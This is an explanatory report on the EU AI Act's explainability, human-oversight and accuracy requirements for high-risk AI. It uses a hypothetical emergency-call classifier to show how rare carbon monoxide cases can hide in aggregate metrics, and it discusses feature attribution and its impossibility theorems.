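# Explainability, human oversight and consistent performance in high-risk AI: what the law requires and whether it can be shown for rare cases

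## What the law requires of high-risk AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for systems that could do more harm. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, and sets disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. Most systems are unregulated under the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cites an estimate of 85% from the time of the proposal. High-risk systems fall between the banned practices and the systems subject to disclosure rules. Companies and public bodies may sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems meet a list of requirements. Three of these are that people can interpret a system's output, that they can oversee the system effectively, and that it performs consistently throughout its lifecycle.

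In a hypothetical example, a dispatch centre uses a tool that classifies 200,000 emergency calls a year as urgent or not urgent. Of these calls, 10,000 are truly urgent, including 20 from people with carbon monoxide poisoning who describe flu-like symptoms.

### How a system becomes high-risk

One way an AI system can be high-risk is by being a regulated product or the safety component of one. The product must fall under an EU product-safety law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and must require a third-party assessment.

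Lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the term covers components intended to prevent or mitigate health and safety risks, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is therefore excluded, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it is still covered if its malfunction could hurt someone. The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

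An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III names eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. Only specified uses within each area count. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a recruiter's spam filter is not. The dispatch tool is on the list because classifying emergency calls is a specified use under essential services.

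A provider may still conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must then document that assessment, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request. This conclusion would be hard to defend for a tool that affects how soon an ambulance leaves. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give practical examples of what falls inside and outside the category. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

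### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the dispatch centre is the deployer. A dispatch centre that builds its own classifier and starts using it is both, so it has the provider's duties too.

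The provider also defines the system's intended purpose. Legally, this includes the uses described in promotional and sales material, as well as in the instructions for use and the technical documentation. If the provider claims in a brochure that the tool handles every kind of emergency call, that claim is part of what the provider has to meet.

High-risk duties apply to whole systems, and a trained model is only one component. The model in the example might be a function that takes the transcript of a call and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system also includes the speech recogniser that produces the transcript, the threshold above which a call counts as urgent, the call-taker's screen, the logs, and whatever happens when the software crashes. Even if a supplier shows that its model scores transcripts very well, the system can still fail because the speech recogniser garbles the words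 of a caller with a strong accent, or because the warning appears in a corner of the screen where nobody looks.

### Output that deployers can interpret

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Much of the article covers the instructions for use. For the dispatch tool, these would have to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Where appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups of people and describe the data behind the system.

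Article 13 requires that the deployer be able to interpret the system's output, but not that the provider explain the model's inner workings. It comes closest to requiring an explanation in a line about the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, which is qualified by "where applicable". On a plain reading, a provider must describe an explanation feature if the tool has one, but need not build one. A score of 0.31 could be interpretable if the call-taker knows how often calls with that score turn out to be urgent and what to do about them. Lawyers and engineers disagree about how much more a deployer needs in order to "interpret" an output.

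### Oversight by people

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

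The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
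- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

In the dispatch centre, this means at least that a call-taker can send an ambulance to a caller whom the tool has marked as not urgent. Article 14 does not specify how many of the tool's errors the call-taker should catch. It requires that people be enabled to oversee the tool, and a call-taker who could have overridden it on all twenty carbon monoxide calls, but had no reason to suspect anything, was in one sense fully enabled. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

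The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Accuracy that lasts

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical level. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers choose the metrics and declare the levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission is supposed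 to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Under Article 15, systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. The means may include backup and fail-safe plans. For systems that go on learning after release, providers must address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, if the dispatch tool retrains itself on its own archive, a carbon monoxide call that it wrongly marked as not urgent may enter the archive under that label, and the next version of the model then learns the mistake. The cybersecurity part of the article covers deliberate attacks, including tampered training data and inputs crafted to make a model err.

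A declared accuracy figure can be true without showing a deployer how the tool performs on rare cases. If the tool catches every urgent call except the twenty carbon monoxide cases, it identifies 9,980 of 10,000, a sensitivity (the share of truly positive cases identified) of 99.8%. The provider could publish that figure in good faith, and Article 15 does not expressly require a separate one for each kind of emergency. Article 13 would require a warning about flu-like descriptions if the provider knew of the problem or could have foreseen it, so a great deal depends on how hard the provider looked.

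Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured how many of the high-risk requirements concern the technology's behaviour. They used the words "shall", "must" and "may" to divide Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations. They then removed permissions, duties of the Commission or assessment bodies, and sentences with no obligation of their own, which left 87. Four raters judged whether each one addressed an AI-specific risk, prescribed a process or required a document. Only a minority addressed AI-specific risks. The raters were engineers and researchers, not lawyers, and an obligation could belong to more than one class, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution. Still, a provider could meet most of the obligations through good procedures and documentation before it had to show anything about how the tool handles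 an unusual call.

### Explanations owed to affected persons

Articles 13 to 15 serve the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), while *Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, gives a right to people affected by its decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. If that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse, they can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

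A caller who waited three hours because the tool had marked the call as not urgent could therefore ask the dispatch centre what the tool contributed to the decision and what else counted. The centre would have to explain its own decision but not reconstruct the model's computation. It may find "the main elements" of the decision hard to state if the call-taker simply followed the score.

The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and it does not cover high-risk products. The law firm Steptoe lists the excluded infrastructure uses as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The right also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, this may limit its practical effect, since the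 EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

### Where the requirements came from

The three requirements began in the voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines named seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety (which covered accuracy, reliability and fallback plans), and transparency (which included explainability). The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned these into legal duties. Articles 13, 14 and 15 already had their present numbers and most of their present wording, though the proposal called deployers "users".

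In their ethical guidance, the experts wanted people to be able to understand and trace an AI system's decisions, and to have its technical processes explained as well. The legal proposal narrowed this to output that users can interpret. Article 86, which gives a right to explanation, was not in the proposal and was added later. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for such a right and, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes some of the credit for the addition.

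Other legislatures have combined similar duties differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to provide for human oversight and, as far as is technically feasible, to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. This duty to explain goes further than Article 13. Colorado's 2024 law focused on the affected person. After an adverse decision in a field such as hiring or lending, it required the deployer to state the principal reasons and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, to allow time to revise it, so anyone with duties in Colorado needs the current text.

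### The dates and the missing standards

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and a year later to products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national supervisory authorities.

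A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Orrick notes that this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems for public authorities. A public dispatch centre that installs its tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore run it for almost four years before Articles 13 to 15 apply to it.

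The right to explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list the right to explanation among the rules whose enforcement began in August 2026. It is uncertain whether a caller could successfully invoke the right before December 2027.

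Most of the harmonised standards whose lateness caused the delay are still missing. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the Official Journal cites it, those who follow it can presume that they comply with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

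On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that EN 18286:2026 was the first of the standards to be cited in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The other standards were unfinished at that point. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

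A provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its system's output is interpretable, its oversight is effective or its accuracy is appropriate. The provider has to decide what "interpretable", "effective" and "appropriate" mean and defend that interpretation.

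## Turning the requirements into claims that can be tested

To test whether a system is "appropriately" accurate, someone must first turn that word into a claim that a measurement could refute. The claim must specify what to measure, on which cases, over what period, and which result counts as failure. For example, "Each calendar year, the tool marks at least 98% of truly urgent calls as urgent" is testable because it would be false if the tool marked only 9,700 of 10,000 such calls as urgent in a year.

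The worked example here is the hypothetical dispatch tool, which handles 200,000 calls a year. Of these, 10,000 are truly urgent, and 20 of the urgent calls come from people with carbon monoxide poisoning who report a headache, nausea and tiredness and believe they have flu. The tool marks a call as urgent if its model's score exceeds a threshold. A call-taker sees the score and the mark and decides whether to send an ambulance.

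Even "truly urgent" needs a definition. Suppose clinicians later review the calls, using hospital records where these exist, and decide whether an ambulance should have left at once. A carbon monoxide call then counts only if a hospital has confirmed the poisoning, so the statistics leave out callers whom the tool marks as not urgent and who recover at home. If the tool misses ten of the twenty calls and five of those ten callers never get a diagnosis, its measured success rate is ten out of fifteen, or 67%, when the true rate is 50%.

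### What an accuracy figure depends on

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of predictions that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) cites the request for standards in which the Commission describes accuracy as a system's ability to perform its intended task and warns against confusing it with the statistical measure. The paper divides the provider's work into four choices, each involving a value judgement.

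The provider first has to choose a metric, and neither accuracy nor sensitivity is enough on its own. A tool that marked all 200,000 calls as not urgent would be right 190,000 times, giving it 95% accuracy but zero sensitivity. A tool that marked every call as urgent would have 100% sensitivity.

A provider that uses more than one metric has to balance them. Suppose the tool catches 9,800 of 10,000 urgent calls and raises 19,000 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 98%, and its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) is 34%. The two are commonly combined into the F1 score, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which is about 0.51 here. A tool with the two percentages swapped would have the same F1 score but miss 6,600 urgent calls instead of 200. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately.

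Another option is to give missed cases a heavier penalty than false alarms. Suppose a rival tool misses only 100 urgent calls but raises 30,000 false alarms. It is better only if a missed call is more than 110 times as bad as a false alarm. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, choosing any such factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists reject that assumption.

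The choice of test data matters as much. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties, such as age or sex, the same in the test set as in the full data. Matching combinations of several properties takes a very large dataset, so developers often match each property separately, and the proportions of the combinations can then differ from those in the full data. They may also fail to stratify on something that matters, such as the device that took a picture. In the dispatch example, a random tenth of a year's calls would contain about two of the twenty carbon monoxide calls. Bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, redraws many test sets from the existing data and measures how much the result varies. If the data contain only two such calls, a redrawn set can repeat them or leave them out, but it can't include any others.

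Finally, the provider sets the pass mark. Human performance is an obvious starting point, but the provider must decide whether to compare the system with the average professional or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The provider must also decide whether every subgroup has to reach the pass mark and how to allow for measurement uncertainty.

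The Act leaves these choices to the provider. But Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to justify its metrics and to report accuracy both overall and for the specific persons or groups on which it intends the system to be used. It is doubtful that people with an undiagnosed poisoning are such a "group". A provider could report accuracy by age and sex, and reasonably believe it had complied, without counting the carbon monoxide calls.

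### Testing the system as well as the model

Accuracy figures in research papers usually describe models, but Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify this as one of the main practical difficulties with the article. On their reading, the provider must assess each component and then work out the system's performance from the combined results.

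The difference between the model's sensitivity and the whole system's can decide whether a claim holds. Suppose the speech recogniser transcribes 95% of urgent calls properly, and the model catches 99% of those but only half of the rest. The system's sensitivity is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 96.6%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% sensitivity for the model on properly transcribed calls, even though the system would fall short of a 98% claim.

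This calculation needs to be checked by playing real recordings through the whole system, because components can fail together. Carbon monoxide poisoning can cause confusion, and a confused caller may speak unclearly and describe the symptoms badly. The recogniser and the model would then tend to fail on the same calls, and average figures for each component would give too favourable a result.

### How much robustness is "appropriate"

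Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues read the first as a general principle and the second as its specification, so "appropriate" robustness means being as resilient as possible. They add that providers may balance requirements against each other and leave some residual risk. For deliberate attacks, Article 15 requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers set a stricter standard for accidental failures because providers have more control over them.

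Given those qualifications, "as possible" cannot mean "at any cost". The phrase probably mainly affects who has to give reasons. If a second speech recogniser would catch fifty urgent calls a year that the tool would otherwise miss, a provider held to an "appropriate" level might say that the tool was good enough without it, but one held to "as resilient as possible" would have to explain why it left the second recogniser out.

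Researchers commonly measure robustness as the gap between performance on ordinary data and performance on altered data. The gap depends on the metric. If background noise makes the tool miss 500 more of the 10,000 urgent calls, sensitivity falls by five percentage points, but accuracy across all 200,000 calls falls by only 0.25 points. A provider could make a fragile tool look robust by reporting only accuracy.

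A robustness claim must also specify the disturbance. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system should withstand. They argue that both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other tested whether a tuberculosis classifier trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen still worked on American ones. Both studies used the same basic measure of performance, but passing one test would be little evidence of passing the other. For the dispatch tool, the relevant disturbances would include bad phone lines, regional accents and panicking callers.

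Tamponi and colleagues want standards to reflect this. They propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with domain-specific standards beneath them that list the likely disturbances in each field. They also propose a repository of test methods that providers can help to update. They say the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead favours a few general standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, but they are less useful to a provider deciding which emergency calls to put in its test set.

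The general approach is ahead so far. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed drafts on transparency and human oversight but no general standard on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's project page for the accuracy part, gives a start date of 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for a separate part on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy standard will be "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect such standards to guide the procedure and leave the value judgements to providers.

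### What "consistent" can mean

Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that "lifecycle" could mean the same as "lifetime", the word used in the article on logging, or could cover everything from design to decommissioning. The wider meaning is awkward because the Act generally exempts systems still in development, unless the provider tests them under real-world conditions. A claim can avoid the problem by stating the period it covers, for example from the first live call until the centre retires the tool, including every update in between.

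Nolte and colleagues suggest interpreting "consistently" as in machine learning research, where performance is consistent if a metric has low variance over time. To calculate the variance for the dispatch tool, an assessor would subtract the average monthly sensitivity from each month's sensitivity, square the differences and average the squares. Nolte and colleagues set no limit on variance, since some variation is unavoidable and the tolerable amount depends on the context.

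Variance is easy to calculate, but it measures only spread. A tool that caught 60% of urgent calls every month would have a variance of zero. Variance also ignores the order of the results, so a steady decline from 99% to 97% over twelve months has the same variance as those twelve figures in random order. A useful claim therefore needs a minimum level of performance and a check for trends, as well as a limit on variance.

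A more serious problem for rare cases is that an average can stay steady while the tool fails on a subgroup. Suppose the tool catches 16 of the 20 carbon monoxide calls and 9,784 of the other 9,980 urgent calls in its first year. In the second year, after an update, it catches 4 of the 20 and 9,796 of the rest. It catches 9,800 of 10,000 urgent calls in both years, so the variance between years is zero.

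If a tool went from catching all twenty carbon monoxide calls to catching none, its overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, even with no gain elsewhere to offset the loss. If calls are independent of one another and true sensitivity is 98%, chance alone moves the yearly figure by about 0.14 points (one standard deviation, the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) and the difference between two years by about 0.2 points. Someone watching only overall sensitivity therefore could not tell the loss of every carbon monoxide call from ordinary variation.

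In everyday use, "consistent" also covers properties that need different tests:

- **The same answer to the same input.** A fixed classifier normally gives one score for one transcript, but a component that draws its output partly at random, as many language models do, may not. An assessor can play one recording through the system fifty times and count how often the mark changes. A tool that wrongly marks the same call as not urgent all fifty times passes this test.
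- **The same level over time and across versions.** Monthly figures show changes over time. For an update, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every call that only the old version got right.
- **The same level across conditions of use.** This means comparing night with day, mobile phones with landlines, and one accent or district with another.

The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" refers most directly to consistency over time and between versions. The Act addresses differences between conditions through the figures for groups in Annex IV and the duty in Article 13 to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy. It does not expressly mention repeated runs, but Article 15 requires resilience to "inconsistencies" within the system, and a mark that changes when the same input is run again is arguably one of them. If a provider declares its tool "consistent"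 without further detail, it is unclear which of these kinds of consistency it tested.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a situation within a system's intended use that is so rare or unusual that the training and test data contain few or no examples of it. People use the term for several problems that need different remedies.

Some situations are so rare in the world that even a representative sample contains very few of them. For example, carbon monoxide poisoning described as flu accounts for one call in 10,000. To get more examples, the provider can pool calls from many centres or years, or stage realistic calls.

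Other cases are common in the world but rare in the data. If the provider trained the tool on calls from a large city, its data may include almost no farm accidents, even though they are routine in the rural district that buys the tool. Ordinary data collection can fix this if someone notices the gap.

A case can also be rare because its features, though individually common, seldom occur together. The data may contain thousands of calls from children, thousands on poor lines and thousands about strokes, but none from a child on a poor line whose grandfather is having a stroke. Measured accuracy can be high for each feature even though the combination has never been tested.

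Finally, some situations are completely new, as calls about Covid-19 were in early 2020. No archive contains them, so the provider can only prepare the system to detect unfamiliar calls and hand them to a person.

Providers can list edge cases from incident records, expert interviews and systematic variation of known calls, but they cannot know that the list is complete. Each method finds only what someone has recorded or can imagine, and there are far too many combinations to check them all. Thirty yes-or-no features of a call give more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). At 200,000 calls a year, the centre would need over 5,000 years to receive every combination, even if none repeated. Tamponi and colleagues, who want a taxonomy of disturbances for every domain, accept that identifying all possible risks is unrealistic.

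Reviewers can sometimes estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the approximate chance that the next case is of an unseen kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If reviewers sorted a year's 200,000 calls into kinds and found 40 kinds with a single call each, the chance would be 40 in 200,000. The centre could then expect about 40 calls of unseen kinds the next year, twice the number of carbon monoxide calls. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the calls and assumes that the mix of calls stays the same. It does not identify the unseen kinds.

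The claim that "the tool handles all edge cases" therefore cannot be tested. A provider can instead name the kinds of edge case it has tested, describe how it searched for others, and state what the system does with a call that resembles none of them.

### The claims for the dispatch tool

Existing checklists help only in part. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties into eleven groups of requirements and attaches checks to each. The checks are either controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, or tests, which examine behaviour. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time, but none measures how many of the system's errors the operator notices.

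Some of the checks that Buscemi and colleagues class as tests also leave the result open. One asks whether the system has faced extreme loads or edge cases, without a pass mark. Another asks whether it provides understandable explanations through a recognised technique, which a tool could do with explanations that had nothing to do with its score. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive, and it is useful for finding gaps in a provider's file. The dispatch centre also needs claims about results, such as these:

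| Subject | Claim | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | In each calendar year, the whole system marks at least 98% of urgent calls as urgent and at most 10% of non-urgent calls | More than 200 missed urgent calls, or more than 19,000 false alarms |
| The rare calls | It marks as urgent at least 90% of confirmed carbon monoxide calls described as flu | Fewer than 18 of 20 |
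| Human oversight | Call-takers send an ambulance at once to at least half of the urgent callers whom the tool marks as not urgent | Fewer than 100 of 200 missed calls |
| Explanations | Deleting the words that the tool highlights as its reasons changes the score more than deleting the same number of random words, in at least 95% of test calls | The highlighted words do no better than random ones in more than 5% of test calls |

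Rare calls need their own claim because the tool could miss all twenty and still meet the overall claim. The number of rare calls a test needs to give a meaningful result is a separate statistical question.

If the overall and oversight claims are both only just met, the tool misses 200 urgent calls, call-takers catch 100 of them, and 9,900 of the 10,000 urgent callers get an ambulance at once. Those 100 calls may not include any cases of carbon monoxide poisoning. If the tool mistakes the poisoning for flu, the call-taker may well do the same, so the oversight claim also needs a separate figure for these calls.

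The explanation claim is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. It would take a separate test with call-takers to show that they understand the highlighted words or make better decisions with them.

The percentages are judgements about how much risk is acceptable, and the Act does not set them. The provider should record them, with reasons, before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a pass mark that the tool has already reached.

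## Explaining a prediction and checking that the explanation is true

Suppose the dispatch tool marks a call as not urgent and highlights the words "flu" and "tired" as the reasons. These highlights are a post-hoc explanation, usually produced by a separate program after the model has scored the call. They can look sensible and still be false, because nothing guarantees that the program picks out the words that affected the score. An explanation can also be true when the model's output is wrong. If "flu" lowered the score of a call from someone with carbon monoxide poisoning, highlighting "flu" is faithful to the model even though the caller needs an ambulance.

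### What each reader needs

A call-taker has to decide within seconds whether to follow the mark, so knowing where the tool tends to fail may be more useful than reasons for one score. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations, since they can judge the raw data themselves, and more on understanding how the model works overall. The survey cites only one study for this.

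A person affected by a decision needs to know what to challenge. The main ruling on this is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profile rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

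The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. In a case like the one the Court decided, a court may find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

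The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter, at least under the GDPR. The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but in the dispatch centre a call-taker makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions like the call-taker's, but its wording is different, and it is not yet clear how much of the ruling courts will apply to it.

An assessor needs enough access to check whether the explanations are true. The Austrian court's appointed expert wanted the customer to be able to check this herself, using a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months. The Court of Justice did not require that list.

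### Models that people can read

The simplest way to get a true explanation is to use a model that is short enough to read. A scorecard for the dispatch tool might start every call at 10 points, add 35 for confusion and 25 for a headache, and mark the call as urgent at 40 points or more. A caller with confusion alone gets 45 points, so the call is urgent. Anyone can check the sum, without a second program to explain it. A shallow decision tree is also short enough to read. If it asks at most three yes-or-no questions per call, it has at most eight outcomes. A generalised additive model is a more flexible scorecard, in which each feature has its own curve instead of a fixed number of points.

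Readable models are especially useful for rare cases, because a reader can work out the result for a call that nobody has made. On this scorecard, a caller with carbon monoxide poisoning who mentions only a headache gets 35 points and no ambulance. The provider can find this from the scorecard alone, without waiting for one of the year's twenty such calls.

But a plain scorecard cannot represent symptoms that matter mainly in combination, unless someone thinks to add a line for the combination. It also needs symptoms as input, so another component has to turn a caller's words, such as "my head's killing me", into "headache". That component is unlikely to be readable.

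### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a popular family of software methods, applies these values to predictions.

The software needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, meaning the score when the model "knows" only those features. The Shapley value of feature j, with d features in all, is

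φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when j joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result equal to the average change over all the orders in which the features could join.

Two invented models use two symptoms, confusion (A) and a headache (B), to estimate the chance that a call is urgent. One is the scorecard above, read as percentages. In the other, the symptoms reinforce each other.

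| Symptoms reported | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Confusion (A) alone | 30% | 45% |
| Headache (B) alone | 20% | 35% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

With two features, both weights are one half. In the interacting model, confusion adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it comes after the headache (from 20 to 70), so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The headache adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after confusion, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 60, which is the difference in points between a caller with neither symptom and a caller with both.

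According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties, given suitable choices of v and of the baseline prediction. These are local accuracy (the values add up to the score minus the baseline), missingness (an absent feature gets a value of zero) and consistency (if a feature comes to contribute more, its value does not fall). The survey also notes that exact calculation is intractable in general. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at twenty features, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

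The attribution is unique only once someone has chosen v, and different choices can give different results. The calculation above compares the caller with someone who has neither symptom. If we instead compare the caller with someone who has a headache, the score starts at 20%, confusion gets all 50 points and the headache gets none. Both calculations are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey that compares the mathematics of these methods, concludes that all of them depend on assumptions. It calls attributions published without such choices "an underdetermined quantity".

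### The impossibility theorems

In the additive model, confusion adds 35 points and the headache adds 25 in either order, so its Shapley values are also 35 and 25. The two models therefore give the same score and the same explanation for a caller with both symptoms. But if the threshold is 40%, the additive model marks a call from someone with confusion alone as urgent, at 45%, and the interacting model does not, at 30%. Someone who had seen only the explanation could not have predicted this difference.

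*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem applies to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the input.

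The theorem also requires conditions on the data and the models. The feature must be able to vary over an interval around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of models must include models that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

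Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know whether raising a feature raises or lowers the score near this input. For any attribution and any local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. There is therefore no guarantee that the user's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases correctly identified) will add up to more than 1, the total for a coin flip. The two-symptom models illustrate the idea, but the theorem does not cover them because a yes-or-no symptom has no interval around it. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

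Models trained on real data might behave better than this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test examples per dataset, moved features up and down by 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour around the input sometimes did much better on tables, but were no better than guessing on images.

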